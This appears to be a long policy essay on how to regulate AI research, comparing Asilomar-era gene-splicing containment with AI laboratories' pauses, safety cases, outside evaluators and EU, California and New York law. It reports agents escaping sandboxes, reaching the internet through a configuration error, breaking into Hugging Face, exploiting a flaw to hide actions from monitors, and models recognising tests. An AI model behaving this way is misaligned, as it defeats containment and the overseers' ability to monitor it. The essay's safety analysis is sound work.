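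The result also depends on whose lives count. Some philosophers would include people who would otherwise be born in later centuries. If there are 10 trillion of them, again an invented figure, the expected losses exceed the expected gains once the probability of catastrophe rises above about one in ten million. A critic can make any probability intolerable by making the loss large enough, but the argument then proves too much.

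Stich found people making this mistake about gene splicing and called it the "doomsday scenario" argument. They argued that the research had to stop because the chance of a catastrophe was not zero. By the same principle, chemists would have to stop too, because their next compound could conceivably be a carcinogen that nobody can contain. It would also rule out stopping gene-splicing research, since a change in the climate might one day cause a famine that only quick genetic changes to crops could prevent. Stich compares this with Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for unbelief might be eternal, but there might also be a jealous god who damns only Christians. Similarly, a thinking machine might destroy humanity, or it might be the only thing that could save humanity from some future plague.

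This is decisive against anyone who argues from bare possibility, but not against Scher and colleagues, whose 10 per cent is hundreds of times the break-even point in the example. For that figure they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measured opinion, and Stich had already asked whose opinions a government should use when well-informed scientists disagree. The respondents were also judging the whole future of such machines, whereas the laboratory in the example is deciding about one run. If a thousand runs each carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the combined chance would be nearly 10 per cent, though each run would look acceptable in the table.

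Stich suggests a way to estimate the risk of gene splicing causing an epidemic, instead of relying on opinion. Somebody would have to create a dangerous microbe, and it would have to escape, survive in nature and compete with the microbes already there. All four must happen, so the overall chance is the product of their probabilities. Scientists could measure how often a weakened strain escaped and survived, and those two figures alone would set an upper limit on the overall chance.

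The method is harder to use on a thinking machine. Unlike a weakened strain of bacteria, an AI model may well get better at getting past barriers as its other abilities improve, so rates measured on one model may not hold for the next. People estimating risks also overlook possible causes of accidents. As Krohn and Weyer recount, a worker's candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975. The main reactor safety study, written a year earlier, did not include burning cable insulation as a possible start of a major accident. Later simulations that allowed for a candle revealed weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

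The critics have a stronger argument in a principle that Stich states and declines to dismiss. Under this principle, people should not allow an activity unless they know with considerable assurance that its chance of leading to disaster is very low. The critic then doesn't have to know *p*, because the laboratory must show that *p* is small. Stich noticed that the principle ignores benefits. Someone must also decide what "very low" means, and in the example millions of lives could depend on the answer.

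### Harm to the machine

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that the machines themselves could suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. People could end the ban early, refine it or extend it in light of new evidence. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and can't recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as inescapably its own. Engineers could create such a system without noticing and then make thousands of copies.

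This is the only one of the four arguments that good containment does not address, because a sealed laboratory protects people outside it but not the machine inside. Metzinger's argument holds only if a machine could be conscious, its suffering would matter as an animal's does, and the research really risks causing that suffering. A thinking machine need not be conscious, and he would have no objection on this ground to a highly intelligent machine that felt nothing.

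The main objection is that there is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody knows what the moratorium forbids. If researchers "knowingly risk" consciousness whenever they can't rule it out, the ban may cover every large AI model and, on some theories, much simpler devices. That reading repeats the mistake in the doomsday argument, with a different potential victim. If researchers "knowingly risk" consciousness only when they have good evidence that a system will be conscious, the ban may cover nothing until it's too late. Metzinger also gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who gives them equal weight would want to know whether the machine might enjoy its life.

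### What the critics propose

Jonas wanted voluntary restraint in acquiring new powers as well as in using them. Russell asked the senators for regulation, including basic safety requirements and the removal from the market of systems that violate them. Removal would not help if a machine did its damage before it went on sale.

Aguirre would intervene earlier, by making companies account for all the computation they use to train and run AI models and capping it by law and through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not careless. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed them. He would still encourage powerful tools that lack the full combination. For the worst outcomes, the caps matter more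 than the liability, because there may be no one left alive to sue.

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed proposal, an international halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They estimate that two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four and five times the upper limit to train, so the agreement would prohibit new training runs of a size that companies have already carried out. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

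They argue that the halt has to be global because, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They acknowledge that countries would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the system would open some paths to authoritarian rule. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

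A halt is worth these losses only if the danger falls during the halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ten-year halt leads to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If safety research in those years cuts the chance of losing all 8 billion people from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the halt saves 72 million expected lives. If it cuts the chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the halt saves 7.2 million expected lives, fewer than the 10 million lost. Someone who agrees with Anthropic that safety research needs advanced systems will doubt that the chance would fall much during a halt.

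The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would let people train more capable systems within the limits. Scher and colleagues want to keep these restrictions as narrow as possible, but Stich's account of how gene splicing began suggests that may be difficult. The crucial step came from work on restriction enzymes, which biologists had pursued with no thought of splicing genes and considered a minor, rather unexciting field. An official listing dangerous topics would probably have left it out. A new algorithm may begin as a page of mathematics, so a ban broad enough to be safe could restrict the thinking that Jonas wanted to leave free.

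## The case for research under conditions

The biologists whose gene splicing Jonas and Stich were arguing about had already tried a course between freedom and a ban. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February an international group met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. The group concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind adequate barriers and that a few experiments should wait until better barriers existed (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

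People who take the middle position on thinking machines accept that building one is research, but of a hazardous kind, so they would let a laboratory go only as far as it can show that its safeguards are adequate. To apply this rule, they need some way of telling how dangerous a system is and somebody who can refuse permission, but they don't need to prove that the machine is harmless or settle the chance of extinction.

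### Air locks and feeble bacteria

The scientists at Asilomar admitted that they could hardly estimate the risks, so they proposed to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. They matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the next, they also stopped pipetting by mouth. Moderate risk called for gloves and for air pressure low enough that air leaked into the room rather than out. At the highest level, staff entered and left through air locks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air from their cabinets.

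The biologists' estimates were rough but reasoned. They rated DNA from mammals and birds riskier than DNA from frogs, for example, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Three kinds of experiment had to wait, in any laboratory: those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using genes for toxins, and those growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

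The participants expected most of their safety to come from the organisms themselves. They wanted bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and vectors (the viruses or loops of DNA that carry a new gene into a bacterium) that couldn't spread to other hosts. Berg and colleagues thought such organisms could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and regarded rooms and cabinets as additional protection. The two kinds of barrier also fail for different reasons. A torn glove doesn't help a bacterium survive in a sewer, so the chance of both barriers failing is roughly the product of their failure rates.

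Scientists had to test a disabled organism rigorously before relying on it, as Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, learned when he built one. He altered the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that its cell wall required a chemical it couldn't get in the human gut. Early versions survived without the chemical by making a sticky coat that held them together, so he had to remove that ability too.

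The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modelled its gene-splicing guidelines on those from the Asilomar meeting, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, which adds that the wider lessons remain controversial. The NIH later relaxed its rules as the feared accidents did not happen. That is a good record, but gene splicing may have been less dangerous than people feared, in which case almost any rules would have seemed to work.

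### What would a disabled model be?

One candidate is a model that can run only on particular machines. A laboratory could encrypt the model's numerical weights so that only certain chips can read them, much as Curtiss's bacterium could grow only where someone supplied the missing chemical. This would hamper a thief. But unlike a bacterium, which has to reach people to infect them, a model could stay on its own chips and send instructions to computers elsewhere, and encryption would do less to prevent that.

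Another is a model with some dangerous ability missing, such as any knowledge of how to break into computers. This may work well for narrow research. But Curtiss could cripple a bacterium without spoiling the experiment because the biologist was studying the inserted gene, not how the bacterium fared outdoors. Someone studying a thinking machine is interested in its general ability to solve problems, and that same ability might get it past a barrier. A model crippled enough to be safe may no longer be what the researcher wanted to study.

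In practice, laboratories rely most on alignment, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. An aligned model would not do harm even if it could, but a model acquires this disposition, if at all, during the same training that makes it capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that alignment is less certain during training, so the company depends more at that stage on monitoring and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software. A biologist could order a tested strain before starting work, but an AI laboratory has to contain a model while still trying to align it.

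Copying and speed make things worse, though less than people sometimes suppose, since bacteria also copy themselves. *E. coli* at its fastest divides about every 20 minutes. Unlike bacteria, a copied file can cross the world as fast as the network allows, and whoever receives it can retrain it, probably for far less than it cost to make, to remove whatever restraint its makers trained in.

Planning is a harder problem because a capable model may recognise a test. Bacteria can't tell a test flask from a sewer, so they behave the same in both if the conditions are the same. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work should stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, good test results are weak evidence of how it will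 behave unsupervised.

The principle of matching containment to risk also applies to AI. But the biologists' best barrier is mostly unavailable to AI laboratories, so they have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Other companies later adopted similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes several companies' conditions for halting development when protections are insufficient.

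These were voluntary promises by competitors. According to AiNews, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements, but only after rigorous checks, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, rewriting its policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps and dropping its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

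A condition that lapses when a rival catches up no longer matches containment to risk, though there is a serious argument for allowing it to lapse. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one reaches the dangerous systems first and the public is no safer. But an experiment doesn't become less risky because someone else is running it too, and no biologist at Asilomar could have skipped the air lock on the ground that another laboratory didn't have one.

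### The pauses of 2026

That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and restarted them one by one as it improved their isolation. In the same weeks, it found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

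On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models meant for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and is trained on its score. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers trained smaller models to gather evidence about behaviour and safeguards. This limit on scale is close to Asilomar's rule about large cultures. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

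The second pause came about three weeks later. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. Before restarting, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, with the models in training cut off from the internet.

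These pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes give up time and money for safety. OpenAI's monitoring alone added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covered. But each pause followed a breach, and the September breach came after the company had strengthened its safeguards and restarted. The public learned of the second restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

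Not every delay is a safety measure. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more systematic condition: a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

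Suppose a laboratory wants to show that a training run won't harm outsiders. It might claim that the model has no route to the internet, and that if the model found one, staff would notice and stop the run before it did damage. The laboratory could support the first claim with the results of a month in which other models tried to get out. It would need drills with response times to support the second. A sceptical reader can then say exactly which claim he doubts, which is hard to do when the laboratory offers only a general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

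OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that it should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

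卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every run that relies on it.

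The Indian Express noted that the September guidelines covered only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since filled some of that gap. It said in November that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported the same month that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

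The case for research under conditions needs a threshold for when stronger safeguards become necessary. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

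Perplexity is convenient, but it measures danger only indirectly. According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The biologists at Asilomar also had a crude scale, but any of them could check which species a gene came from.

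### Who judges the case

The obvious objection is that the developer judges the safety of its own work. At OpenAI, senior staff hold the vetoes, and they will often have spent months on the model and know what a delay would cost the company. Even if they are honest, they may be too easily persuaded by a safety case. The Asilomar scientists also wrote rules for themselves, and many people have criticised them for it, but a funding agency soon took over the rules and could withhold money from those who broke them.

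Insiders can fairly reply that they understand the system best. A visiting inspector may spend weeks learning what an engineer already knows, and could leak valuable secrets. Written dissent and individual vetoes are also better than leaving the decision to the person running the project.

People who know a system well aren't necessarily good at finding its faults. Berg and colleagues saw this in their own field, molecular biology. The researchers who built new organisms didn't generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, so they needed help from people who did.

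Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a laboratory with access to its systems, an arrangement meant to combine independence with close knowledge. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

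An earlier pilot suggests what such people could contribute. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

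Outsiders can find faults that insiders miss, but finding a fault gives them no power to stop a run. Evaluators invited by a company may also worry about being invited back. Outside evaluation would answer the objection much better if evaluators could publish without permission and someone other than the developer had to accept the safety case. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that OpenAI wanted Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements based on capability. But according to InfoCom, the company's November proposal left open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

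### Chalk for a doomed climber

A stranger objection is that good safeguards could make things worse, and independent judges would not resolve it. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse to give it to her. Safeguards may similarly let AI advance past the stage at which we could survive a failure.

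The argument needs four assumptions:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to turn out.
3. Safeguards raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

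The second assumption needs examining. Suppose people build five generations of AI. In this invented example, a failure in the first generation kills 10,000 people, and a failure in each later generation kills ten times as many as in the last, so a failure in the fifth kills 100 million. Better safeguards lower the chance of failure in every generation. The result depends on what people do after a failure.

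| Chance of failure in each generation | Expected deaths if the first failure ends the work | Expected deaths if the work continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.9 million | 55.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | 7.4 million | 11.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

In the middle column, mediocre safeguards are worse than poor ones, as the argument predicts, even though failure is no longer certain. Poor safeguards usually lead to an early disaster that frightens everyone into stopping, and only very good safeguards do better. In the last column, safeguards always help, because the work continues after an early failure. The objection therefore holds only if an early failure ends the work, or at least makes later failures much less likely or less severe.

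Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become good enough to escape the problem. Every safeguard depends somewhere on a fallible person or device, and preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. They suggest that hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They also reject the hope that society will learn from its failures, comparing safeguards to a climber's chalk and arguing that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This argument overlooks the possibility that chalk also reduces the number of falls if the climber keeps climbing.

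The events of 2026 are weak evidence for the last column. The July break-in was nowhere near a failure by their definition, and OpenAI paused, made repairs and carried on. Governments might react very differently to 10,000 deaths.

Laboratories can also learn from much smaller failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. Staff paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. Safeguards like these let some failures happen early, while they are still harmless.

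Cappelen and colleagues also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having, because a falling climber could grab one. Containment may be worth having for the same reason, if it limits the damage when a model misbehaves.

The third assumption fails if the conditions include a point beyond which research may not go. Asilomar set such a limit by deferring some experiments, and Anthropic's original promise to pause was another. A safety case sets a limit only if reviewers are prepared to reject it and the company stops when they do. If reviewers approve every case after a few repairs, the process helps the work continue without limiting it. A laboratory could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many cases its reviewers had rejected.

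## Where research ends

Suppose that a company finishes training a model on Friday and decides not to sell it yet. On Monday its engineers study how the model solves problems. On Tuesday they have it write the software that will train its successor. They are still researchers by job title, but they have begun to use the model. LeCun wants governments to regulate applications and leave research alone, so on his view, whether governments should regulate Tuesday's work depends on whether it is still research.

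### Three tests

Aim, place and effect are three tests of whether an activity is research. An activity passes the test of aim if the people doing it want only knowledge, which is close to what the *Frascati Manual* means by pure basic research. It passes the test of place for as long as it stays inside the laboratory, and the test of effect only if no outsider bears a serious risk from it.

It is very hard for outsiders to check a researcher's aim, because engineers can change their aims without changing anything in the machine. Most researchers also have several aims. A doctoral student may want to understand how a network stores facts, and also want a job at a company that would profit from the answer. If "only knowledge" is taken literally, she and most of her colleagues fail the test.

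Place is much easier to check, since an inspector can find out where the computers are and who has the passwords. But walls confine a program less well than they confine bacteria. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI security test. A test based on place isn't much use unless it considers where a system's actions take effect, which amounts to asking whether containment holds.

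The test of effect has to leave out what readers later do with published results, or nearly all publication would count as use. A mathematician who publishes a faster way of factoring large numbers may help thieves read bank traffic, but the thieves do the harm. The test's main weakness is that somebody has to apply it before the experiment, when people know least about the risk.

| Activity | Aim: knowledge only? | Place: inside the laboratory? | Effect: no serious risk to outsiders? |
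|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory trains a small model | Usually | Yes, until it publishes the model | Yes, if the model is too weak to do much harm |
| A company evaluates an unreleased research model | Partly, since the results also help it decide what to sell | Yes, if the test environment holds | Often unknown until the tests are over |
| A company uses its own model to build the next one | No, if it means to sell the next one | Yes, if the model's actions stay inside | Depends on what both models can do |

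The university laboratory easily passes the test of effect, but hardly anyone wanted to stop it. The company's evaluation is a harder case because engineers run it partly to find out whether the model is dangerous, so they can't know beforehand that running it is safe. Yet critics of the AI laboratories want more evaluation. An activity that fails the test therefore needn't automatically stop, but the researcher can't claim a scientist's usual freedom to work without outside permission.

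The tests give the most clearly different results when a company uses its last model to build the next one. If a laboratory is wherever the company's staff and computers are, nearly everything the company does before a product launch is research.

### What European law exempts

The European Union's AI Act contains two research exemptions. According to Recital 25, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, the exemptions exist because the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. The AI Act Explorer reproduces the recital in full.

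Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which someone specifically developed them and put them into service. A model that a company uses both to study language and to answer customers' letters doesn't qualify, because it has two purposes. A physicist who uses a general commercial model probably can't rely on the exemption either, because the model wasn't developed specifically for science. Recital 25 confirms that the Act still applies to any other AI system used for research.

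Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption doesn't depend on motive, so a company that is openly developing a product can train and test it for years. The exemption ends when the company sells or starts using the product.

Testing in real-world conditions falls outside the Article 2(8) exemption, even before launch. A company can try out a recruitment program on invented applications without the Act applying, but not on real job-seekers. The rule depends on where the testing happens, but it clearly also reflects concern for the effects, because real applicants may miss out on jobs.

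Neither exemption depends on how dangerous the system is. Before release, Article 2(8) applies equally to a spam filter and to a model that alarms its own developers. Legislators could argue that most research is harmless and that they were mainly writing a product safety law. But the exemption relies on the assumption that a system can't do much harm until somebody puts it to use.

### Does the Act cover a company's own use?

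The EU AI Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for its own work. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out arguments for and against the view that the Act covers it.

Pistillo finds four ways to bring internal deployment under the Act. The most direct is the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", wording that doesn't require an outside customer. The definition of placing on the market could also cover a company's internal use, because it includes supply for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge. European Commission guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example. Pistillo has doubts about this reading, since few people would say a tool that never leaves a company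 is on the market.

The other two depend on who uses the system and where. The Act applies to "deployers" in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. A developer's European staff seem to fit that definition. The Act also applies when a company outside Europe runs a system whose output people use in Europe. Pistillo imagines such a company running an AI researcher outside Europe and sharing its findings with colleagues in a European office.

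All four need some connection with Europe. A company that ran its model in California, for staff there, could probably stay outside the Act until the work or its results reached Europe. This is a large gap, given how much of the most advanced research happens in the United States.

Most of the argument against coverage rests on the Act's treatment of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act applies to AI systems once someone puts them into service, but to general-purpose models only when someone places them on the market. Its definition of general-purpose models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. Taken at face value, these provisions let a company use its best model internally for as long as it likes.

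Pistillo replies that a model can do little by itself. To do research, it needs access to files, computers and other tools, and a model connected to these is part of an AI system. According to Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would strangely cover weaker internal systems but exempt the most capable ones.

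This is a good reply, but Pistillo quotes one relevant sentence of Recital 97 only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the obligations for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's post would be exempt. One that builds the company's next product might not be, but engineers could perhaps have built the product without it a year later, so it's unclear whether the model is "essential".

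The sole-purpose exemption might still protect a model that does AI research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo draws two criteria, scale and purpose, from REACH, the European regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis in controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it puts work connected with developing a product in a separate category.

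By these criteria, a clear example of science would be a "model organism", an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Another is a model that OpenAI built with a design similar to the outdated GPT-2, but with most of its internal numbers forced to zero to make its calculations easier to follow. Making a company's chips do more work per hour would be product development.

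Neither scale nor purpose reliably shows where research ends. The discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider took a machine far beyond laboratory scale, and one of the papers announcing it had about 3,000 authors. Purpose can also change, since a company researcher may find a new learning method out of curiosity and the company may then build its next model on it. Pistillo acknowledges both difficulties. He notes that Europe's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded work as scientific research and doesn't mention scale.

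He favours a reading in which the law applies once a company puts a system to use, even internally, while earlier research stays exempt. On that reading, the law would have applied to the engineers in the opening example from Tuesday. But he leaves open how much of the training Article 2(8) protects. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises his memorandum, is less cautious and places both the initial training and later refinement outside the Act. Later refinement can include reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused twice in 2026 because of safety concerns.

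Pistillo notes that once a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk falls under the Act, its provider has to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including during development. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. A company that plans to sell in Europe therefore has less freedom in the laboratory than Article 2(8) seems to give it. Pistillo treats whether the Act applies to internal deployment as an open question. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a European Commission text, records requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions.

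### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, avoids most of this by mentioning internal use directly. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have this duty. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

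The test depends on effect, whatever the researchers' motives, and applies only to organisations large enough to make it worthwhile. A university laboratory falls outside it because it can't afford the computation, even though the university's revenue may be well over $500 million. A developer covered by the test needs nobody's permission. It writes and publishes its own account of how it handles the risks, and must then follow it.

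New York's legislators focused more on who was doing the research. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, but it excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption would not have covered a university selling access to a large model, or a company running the same experiment as a university. The state later amended the act to resemble California's more closely, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to what legislators wanted than to the duties universities will have when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

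The exclusion reflects the fact that universities usually publish their work and have little to sell. It is weaker as a safety rule, because a large model is equally capable of breaking into a computer whether a university or a company runs it.

### How much of the research AI already does

Legislators could treat internal use as minor when it meant a chatbot helping with emails. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People struggled to review it all, and review became the slowest part of the process.

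In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

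Anthropic made the measurement itself, using internal records that included staff messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's acknowledgement that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The percentage also may not reflect how much the model's work matters, since a model could lead hundreds of routine tests while people made the one decision that determined whether the next model was any good. The rise since February is probably better evidence than the 26 per cent figure, if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

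An outside check by METR followed in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

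These estimates are far from settled. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how people analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Readers can't check the conclusion themselves, though they have an outside assessment as well as the company's own claims.

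Employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure. In informal polls and interviews, they said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Perhaps they were flattering themselves, or the model. But even an accurate 12 could produce a modest overall gain, because of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on work that AI makes *s* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole project is

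1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Assume for illustration that AI speeds up only half of a project's work. If that half goes 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for a training run to finish, however quickly they wrote the code. But by the same calculation, progress would speed up sharply if AI took over the slow half as well.

### Work that builds its own successor

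People have long used their tools to build better ones. In 1962, programmers at MIT wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, and used it to compile itself. Nobody thought they had stopped doing research. A defender of the laboratories can reasonably ask why using a language model to build a better one should be different.

A model that leads a task decides more than the compiler did. The compiler translated what its programmers had written, and they had to think of any improvement themselves. The model chooses many of the steps, and the result may be a system that is better at choosing them. The comparison with the compiler therefore fits much of the work at AL3, less of it at AL4, and hardly any at AL5.

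Such work could be pure research if judged by its aim. A university group might build a self-improving system simply to see whether its improvement levelled off. Anthropic, however, has products to sell. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the removals from METR's report partly on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

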